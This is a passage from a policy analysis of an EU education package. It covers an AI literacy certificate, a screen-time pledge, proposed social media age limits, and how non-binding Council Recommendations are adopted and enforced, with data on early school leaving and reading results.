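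Self-ratings are a poor guide to skill. In Austria, 94% of people rated their computer skills average or better, but only 39% reached that level in a practical test, according to the ECDL Foundation's *Perception and Reality* (2018). The foundation runs the computer licence, so it has an interest in showing that people need testing, but school surveys point the same way. In the 2018 round of ICILS, the digital skills survey, girls scored higher than boys, while boys were more confident about specialised tasks.

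AI may widen the gap between confidence and skill. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from an American law school entrance test with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This last finding is a correlation among adults, but it is a reason to be cautious about certifying pupils with a questionnaire or a quiz on how AI works.

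A performance test is feasible. Marie Hornberger, Arne Bewersdorff and Claudia Nerdel (2023) built a mostly multiple-choice test for German university students that distinguished fairly well between levels of knowledge. Such questions are cheap to mark, but they test knowledge of AI better than skill in using it. Tasks closest to real use, such as checking a chatbot's answer, take longer and cost more to score. They also need a controlled AI system, because pupils with free access to a chatbot could ask it for the answers.

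### Whether lessons change what pupils do

At the launch, Mînzatu said the certificate would help pupils understand how AI works, check its answers, spot manipulation and "know when to switch off", Naharnet reported. An exam can test the first three reasonably well, but switching off is a habit, and a pupil can describe it perfectly in an exam without practising it.

One small Estonian experiment gives reason for caution. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave some final-year secondary pupils a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the pupils then worked on maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They accepted the wrong suggestions about 52% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Pupils who had read it also ignored more of the correct suggestions, so it had apparently made them more suspicious but no better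 at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

One randomised trial suggests that longer courses can work where a single text does not, at least in media literacy. *Countering Misinformation Early*, by Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues (2025), describes the trial, which involved about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in Bihar, India. After four months of classes on health misinformation, pupils were better at telling true claims from false ones and said they relied less on unreliable sources. The effects were still there four months later, and the pupils' parents had improved too. However, much of the evidence on behaviour comes from the pupils' own answers, and results from Bihar may not carry over to Europe.

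Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were generally more receptive to AI, partly because it seemed magical to them. AI lessons may therefore make pupils less keen to use it. That could disappoint a ministry hoping for enthusiastic users, but it would fit the framework's aim of teaching pupils when to say no.

The pilot could test pupils' behaviour directly, which would be more informative than counting the certificates awarded. Some months after the lessons, schools could give pupils an ordinary piece of work to do with an AI assistant set up to make mistakes, and count how many they catch. Schools could then compare the results with those of pupils who had not yet taken the course.

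### Keeping the syllabus up to date

AI changes quickly, and the framework took 13 months to go from draft to final version. In December 2025 Piacentini wrote that humans still outperformed AI in PISA mathematics, which is no longer true. The final framework's background knowledge includes the claim that AI lacks critical thinking and originality, which a well-informed 15-year-old could already reasonably dispute. In a basic task, pupils match AI with summarising and search engines with research, although search engines now answer many queries with AI.

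Tips for spotting fakes are the part of AI literacy that goes out of date fastest. In *As Good as a Coin Toss* (2024), Di Cooke and colleagues asked 1,276 people to tell real images, audio and video from AI-generated ones, and participants were right about 51% of the time. Generators have improved since. If "flag the AI" rewards pupils for noticing odd hands or lighting, it will test a skill that was weak to begin with and will be nearly useless by 2029. Pupils would be better taught to ask where a video came from and who else has reported the event, because these checks do not depend on the generator making mistakes.

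It would be sensible to keep the outcomes general and replace the tasks often. A pupil should be able to check a claim, explain in broad terms how data affects a system's output and decide what work to do alone, whichever chatbot is current. The tasks do depend on current chatbots, so somebody has to revise them every year and pay for the work. The computer licence has survived for three decades partly because its owner publishes new versions of the syllabus. The AI certificate should at least show the year of the version that the pupil passed.

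### The Healthy Screens Pledge and the age limits

The Commission has only outlined its plan for a European Healthy Screens Pledge. The Brussels Times reports that it would offer tools and guidance on online safety and screen time. Because a pledge is voluntary, its effect depends heavily on who makes it. If families only receive more advice, it will probably change little, just as sending research summaries to English schools did not improve results.

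A pledge is more likely to work if many parents make it together. In 2023, parents' associations at eight primary schools in Greystones, Ireland, agreed on a voluntary code to keep smartphones from children until secondary school, so that no child would be the only one without a phone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) measured this pressure among American university students. The average TikTok user wanted $59 to give up the app alone for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the university, themselves included, give it up. School pupils may differ from university students, but the result suggests that the Commission should aim the pledge at whole classes or schools.

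Age limits are a separate and much stronger measure. In July 2026, an expert panel appointed by the Commission recommended restricting "social media+" across the EU for children under 13. The panel used the term for services with features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and persistent notifications (Euronews, 2026). The term also covers video games and AI chatbots with similar features, and governments could set higher age limits (Rankin, 2026, *Ursula von der Leyen pledges EU-wide social media ban for children*).

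Von der Leyen took up the idea in her State of the Union speech on 16 September. McNeil and Chan (2026) report in *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13* that children under 13 would have no access to social media. Those aged 13 to 15 could have "mini accounts" supervised by a guardian, with limited features and time, and platforms would have to be designed safely for those aged 15 to 18. Scott (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s* that a leaked draft of the law, the EU Kids Act, also covered chatbots and online games. Unlike the measures on AI literacy, the Act would be binding, because the EU can regulate companies that sell services across its single market. Member states still have to debate and vote on the proposal, which could take years.

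Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Simeon de Brouwer of EDRi, a digital rights group, told McNeil and Chan that it "merely delays" young people's exposure to harm and leaves the platforms' business model unchanged. In 5Rights Foundation's *Joint statement on the 'Child safety online' report* (2026), more than 140 organisations and experts asked for binding design rules for every service open to minors, up to the age of 18. The Next Web (2026) reported that platforms argue strict age limits will push children towards unmoderated services. The Irish Times' *Social media age limits* (2026) called checking users' ages a big obstacle. To keep children out, platforms generally have to ask adults for proof of age as well.

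The business-model objection is the most persuasive, because a feature that is bad for children at 12 does not become harmless when they turn 15. But it supports adding design rules more than dropping the age limit, and von der Leyen's plan includes such rules for older teenagers. Whether those rules have any effect depends on how the final law defines "safe design".

### Teaching AI while limiting screens

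Mînzatu justifies doing both by arguing that AI tutoring and personalised learning have "nothing to do with the addictive algorithms of platforms". This holds for a tutor that a school has chosen to teach fractions and that stops when the lesson ends. It is less convincing for general chatbots, which many pupils already use for schoolwork and may also use for company. The Commission's panel grouped some chatbots with social media, and its framework includes a task on the features that make chatbots hard to stop using.

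Others object to screens in school. In October 2026 more than 150 British health professionals warned their government of a crisis in children's physical and developmental health linked to screen-based learning, according to Tes' *Experts warn of health crisis linked to school screen time* (2026). Calling it a crisis does not show that lessons on screens caused it, but parents could still reasonably ask why the Commission wants a pledge on screen time at home while it helps schools buy more software. Part of the answer is that pupils can learn much of the framework without a screen, which the Commission could emphasise more.

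Age limits and AI lessons can support each other if the timing is right. British organisations warn in Internet Matters' *Joint letter on children's media literacy* (2026) that a ban alone creates a "cliff edge" when teenagers suddenly gain access, and that children who get round it may be afraid to report what they see. They add that teaching cannot make up for weak regulation. Under von der Leyen's plan, European children would get their first supervised accounts at 13, two years before they could earn the certificate. The learning outcomes for 11- and 12-year-olds would reach children before they open an account, so they deserve more of the Commission's attention than the certificate.

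## How the proposals would be adopted, carried out and checked

The Commission can start the AI certificate and the School Alliances without a vote by ministers. Its two proposed Council Recommendations do need one, and both were still awaiting adoption in early December 2026. Even if adopted, they would not be binding, so many people between Brussels and the classroom would have to choose to act on them.

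### From proposal to classroom

The table follows a hypothetical request and shows who could stop or weaken it. In this example, the text on basic skills asks governments to provide a tutor for every nine-year-old who reads poorly.

| Stage | Who decides | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Officials from all member states, in the Council's Education Committee | They add "where appropriate" or change "every" to "more" |
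| Final preparation | Member states' ambassadors to the EU | One government maintains an objection and the text waits |
| Vote | Education ministers | Too few countries vote in favour |
| National plan | The government, or regions where they run schools | The plan lists tutoring that already exists |
| Budget | Finance ministry and national parliament | They provide no new money |
| Delivery | Local authorities, heads and teachers | The school cannot find tutors |

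Neither proposal needs unanimity. Ministers adopt education recommendations by qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The same majority applies to the points of Article 153 that the Commission chose in July for the teachers' text. Four countries can block a text if together they have more than 35% of the EU's population.

Ministers prefer to agree on education texts by consensus, so officials tend to soften the wording until the most reluctant government can accept it. Ministers need unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes, but the Commission usually accepts their changes because it prefers a weaker recommendation to none.

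When an EU text needs consensus, one government can delay it, as Hungary did in 2025 with the resolution that sets the EU's education targets for 2030. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Resolution on the second cycle of the strategic framework* (2025) records that officials had worked on the text since July and that all delegations but one agreed. The dispute was over a target for students' mobility. Ambassadors failed to approve the text on 14 November, and ministers failed on 27 November because of Hungary's opposition, according to Agence Europe's *No consensus in EU Council to adopt revised strategic priorities*. Ministers approved it seven months later and kept the target they had adopted in 2024, that 23% of graduates should have spent time abroad. The new recommendations do not need consensus, so the other 26 governments could outvote Hungary if it objected to either of them.

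After adoption, national governments are responsible for carrying out the proposals, along with lower levels of government in some countries. Germany's 16 states run its schools, and under the German constitution a representative of the states negotiates for the whole country when the Council discusses mainly school matters. Belgium's language communities and Spain's regions also have wide powers over education. A national minister who votes for tutoring in the Council may therefore have little power to provide it.

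Governments can also be slow to write national plans. In June 2021 ministers adopted the European Child Guarantee, a recommendation on help for poor children, and gave governments nine months to produce action plans. Most missed the deadline, though nearly all eventually wrote a plan.

### Where the two proposals stand

Education ministers met on 19 November, two weeks after the launch. They adopted conclusions on science and technology education and on the skills people need to deal with AI, according to a press release from Romania's education ministry (Ministerul Educației și Cercetării, *Comunicat de presă*, 2026). Officials had negotiated both texts before the meeting but had barely had time to read the Commission's new proposals.

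The discussion still overlapped with the package. In the conclusions on science and technology, ministers named the shortage of qualified teachers as a common problem and invited governments to support teacher training. In the conclusions on AI, they urged governments to use existing EU frameworks when updating curricula, as The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026) reports. That should help the Commission promote its AI literacy framework. Romania's minister, Valentin-Sorin Costreie, warned that AI could weaken people's ability to think. He also presented a paper on education for democratic resilience, which seven other countries backed and which included solid basic skills for all.

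The Commission's education and skills summit was due to follow in Brussels on 20 November, with education ministers attending, according to Agence Erasmus+ France's *Sommet européen de l’éducation* (2026). Xinhua reported that the summit's purpose was to start carrying out the package. The Commission could plan that start before any vote because it already controls several parts of the package, including the Erasmus+ calls.

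The European Parliament has no vote on either recommendation, because the treaty lets the Council adopt such texts alone. Its members can still debate them and pass resolutions. Mînzatu promoted the Teachers Agenda at the seminar in the Parliament on 18 November. The Parliament has much more power over funding, since it must consent to the EU's long-term budget and shares in writing the Erasmus+ law. During its November visit to Brussels, the Romanian delegation also met Siegfried Mureșan, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the 2028–2034 budget.

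Ministers took five months to adopt the recommendation on Pathways to School Success in 2022 and seven months to adopt two on digital education in 2023. At that pace, they would adopt the new recommendations between April and June 2027, when Lithuania will chair the Council's meetings.

### How the EU can put pressure on governments

The main political tool is the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies. Each spring, the Commission publishes a report on each country and proposes recommendations for it, which ministers adopt in summer. Education has long been part of this review, but the Commission strengthened the link in November 2025, when it proposed, for the first time, a recommendation on human capital addressed to every member state. Its aims include stronger basic skills, and ministers adopted it on 9 March 2026.

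In its proposal for a second such text, dated 24 November 2026, the European Commission says it will analyse the common concerns in its country reports where they are relevant, and "may" address them in the recommendations to individual countries. It will follow progress in the Joint Employment Report, an annual survey of jobs and skills. The new proposal cites the package but emphasises clean energy, defence and AI. The first text remains valid, so basic skills are still a common concern, but they will compete for attention with two sectors on which governments are spending heavily.

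Governments often ignore the recommendations they receive through the Semester. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, found in its 2020 special report, *The European Semester*, that governments had fully or substantially carried out only 26% of the recommendations issued to individual countries between 2011 and 2018. They had made some progress on many others, and large reforms can take years, so the figure is not quite as bad as it looks. But a recommendation that names one country and one problem should be harder to ignore than a text addressed to all 27 member states.

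The Commission can also apply milder pressure through publicity. Its annual Education and Training Monitor compares countries and devotes a chapter to each, giving journalists and opposition parties findings to quote. Besides the planned teacher dashboard, the Commission intends to add one on citizenship education, according to its July outline.

The Monitor tracks results better than it traces their causes. In their June resolution, ministers in the Council of the European Union noted a "lack of systematic evidence of national reforms as a follow-up to EU initiatives", which an official evaluation had called a major gap. They also insisted on keeping reporting within existing structures and limiting the administrative burden. Ministries do have too many forms to fill in, but closing the gap requires asking governments what they have changed.

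The Commission has more influence when it can attach conditions to funding. Between 2014 and 2020, a country had to have a strategy for reducing early school leaving before it could spend European Social Fund money on the problem. This turned part of a non-binding 2011 recommendation into a condition for payment. From 2021, the EU's pandemic recovery fund went further by paying governments when they completed agreed reforms and investments. Romania's plan, for example, included about €500 million to stop pupils dropping out.

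The Commission wants to use a similar method for much of the 2028–2034 budget. Each country would agree a national plan with the Commission, covering among other things the problems raised in the Semester, and would be paid as it reached agreed milestones. If governments accept this, a country with weak basic skills could have some of its EU money depend on school reform.

Such conditions work best on countries that receive a lot of EU money, such as Romania and Bulgaria. They matter much less to the Netherlands, even though its reading scores have fallen steeply. Milestones also tend to measure what is easy to count. In a 2023 report on the recovery fund, the auditors concluded that its monitoring system measured progress in carrying out plans but not how well the plans worked. For example, a government can prove that it hired 1,000 tutors long before anyone knows whether the children read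 better.

### What earlier EU texts achieved

The EU has set targets for early school leaving and for reading since 2003. Early leavers are people aged 18 to 24 who have at most a lower secondary education and are no longer in education or training. The table's figures for early leavers come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and its reading figures come from PISA. The oldest reading figure covers only the countries with comparable data.

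| Measure | 2000–02 | 2009–11 | 2018–20 | Latest | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early leavers | 16.9% (2002) | 13.2% (2011) | 9.9% (2020) | 9.3% (2024) | Below 10% |
| Low performers in reading | 21% (2000) | 20% (2009) | 22.5% (2018) | 31.3% (2025) | Below 15% |

The EU met its target for early school leaving, with the rate dropping below 10% just in time for the 2020 deadline. Ministers had adopted a recommendation on it in June 2011 and asked for national strategies by the end of 2012, but the rate was already falling. It fell by 3.7 percentage points in the nine years before the recommendation and by 3.3 points in the nine years after. The second fall was slightly larger in proportional terms (25% against 22%), and further progress probably gets harder as the rate declines. On either measure, the figures show no clear change of pace after 2011.

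By a rough calculation, Spain and Portugal account for well over a third of the later fall in the EU's rate, though they have only about an eighth of its young adults. Spain's rate dropped from 26.3% in 2011 to 16% in 2020, and Portugal's from 23% to 8.9%.

Spain and Portugal both had strong national reasons to improve. Spain's building boom had offered teenagers well-paid work without qualifications, and *Returns to Education and Educational Outcomes* (Ainhoa Aparicio-Fenoll, 2016) linked the boom to lower school enrolment among young men. When it collapsed in 2008, teenagers lost that reason to leave school. Portugal raised its school leaving age to 18 and greatly expanded vocational courses. The European Social Fund paid for many of those courses, so EU money probably helped Portugal more than any EU text did.

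Experience in other countries also suggests that national laws on schooling matter much more than whether a minister has signed a recommendation. Hungary lowered its school-leaving age from 18 to 16 under a law passed six months after ministers adopted the recommendation, and its early-leaving rate rose from 11.4% in 2011 to 12.5% in 2018. Türkiye, which is outside the EU, extended compulsory schooling to 12 years in 2012 and cut its rate from about 42% to 27% between 2011 and 2020.

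The recommendation may still have done some good. A 2019 study for the Commission by the consultancy Ecorys concluded that it had helped shape national policies, more in some countries than in others. The study relied largely on policy documents and interviews, which are good evidence that officials used the text but not of how many teenagers stayed in school as a result. The Court of Auditors examined EU spending on education in *EU education objectives* (2016) and found the programmes well aligned with EU aims, but criticised how they measured performance.

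The EU missed its reading targets for 2010 and 2020. In 2003 ministers aimed to cut the share of low performers by a fifth by 2010, to about 17%. They then aimed for less than 15% by 2020, and have now set the same target for 2030.

It would be wrong to blame the EU for the decline in reading, just as it would be wrong to credit it with the fall in early school leaving. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of low performers in reading rose by about 11 percentage points in the EU and by about ten across the OECD. The comparison is far from perfect because more than half of the OECD's members are EU countries, but it gives no sign that EU membership made reading scores fall faster or more slowly. It does suggest that two decades of common EU targets were too weak to offset whatever caused the decline.

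Governments also have more direct control over attendance than over learning. They can keep teenagers in education by changing the leaving age or opening new courses. Improving reading is harder because it requires changing what thousands of teachers do every day, and the new recommendation on basic skills depends on such changes.

Research on how governments use EU education cooperation gives further reason for modest expectations. *Policy learning and governance of education policy in the EU* (Bettina Lange and Nafsika Alexiadou, 2010) distinguishes several ways countries learn from one another. Some exchange ideas openly, while others promote their own policies abroad or take part only superficially. A government that takes part superficially can report plenty of activity to Brussels without changing anything at home.

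### Too weak, or too intrusive

Some of the package's likely critics would like it to do more. In ETUCE's *Union of Skills*, written about the 2025 strategy that led to the package, the teachers' unions warned that higher security spending must not come at the expense of education, but a Council Recommendation cannot prevent that. When Mînzatu presented the package, she called for education to be central to national economic strategies and budget decisions (Cyprus News Agency, 2026), but she could only appeal to the governments that write those budgets.

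Regional authorities have a different complaint. EARLALL, an association of regions that work on lifelong learning, objected in *European Education and Skills Summit 2025* that the previous year's summit treated regions as "mere implementers". This is a practical problem because in several countries the regions would have to hire the tutors and advisers.

National governments worry more about interference. Agence Europe's *European ministers support ‘Union of Skills’, on condition of complementarity* reports that ministers welcomed the Union of Skills when they debated it in May 2025, but were cautious about how it would be governed. In their June 2026 resolution they agreed only to explore "the possible development" of School Alliances, although the first pilots were due to start about three months later. The Commission did not need their permission to fund these projects through Erasmus+,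 but a minister could fairly feel that it had made the decision before consulting them.

Recommendations in general can also be criticised as undemocratic, because the European Parliament does not vote on them and national parliaments cannot use the EU's "yellow card", a procedure for challenging draft laws that they think go beyond the EU's role. Sacha Garben raised a similar concern in *EU Higher Education Law* (2011), calling the Bologna Process "harmonization by stealth". Through that process, which began with a non-binding declaration in 1999, most European countries adopted bachelor's and master's degrees. It is the best evidence that non-binding texts can have an effect, but national governments drove it, often because it helped them push through reforms they already wanted.

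It is hard to call the two recommendations overreach, since any government can decline to follow them. The criticism applies more to conditions on EU funds, because a poor region cannot easily turn down the money, while a rich country would lose little by ignoring the same advice. If governments approve such conditions in the next budget, they could limit the intrusion by agreeing on the result, such as fewer children who cannot read at nine, and letting each country choose its methods.

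The package is too weak, as critics complain, but the treaties rule out a binding law. Ministers could still strengthen the recommendations by setting a date for each government to publish what it has changed, what it spent and how it will measure the effect. This commitment would be political rather than legal, and it would not change who makes decisions about schools. It would also give the Monitor the evidence that ministers noted was missing.
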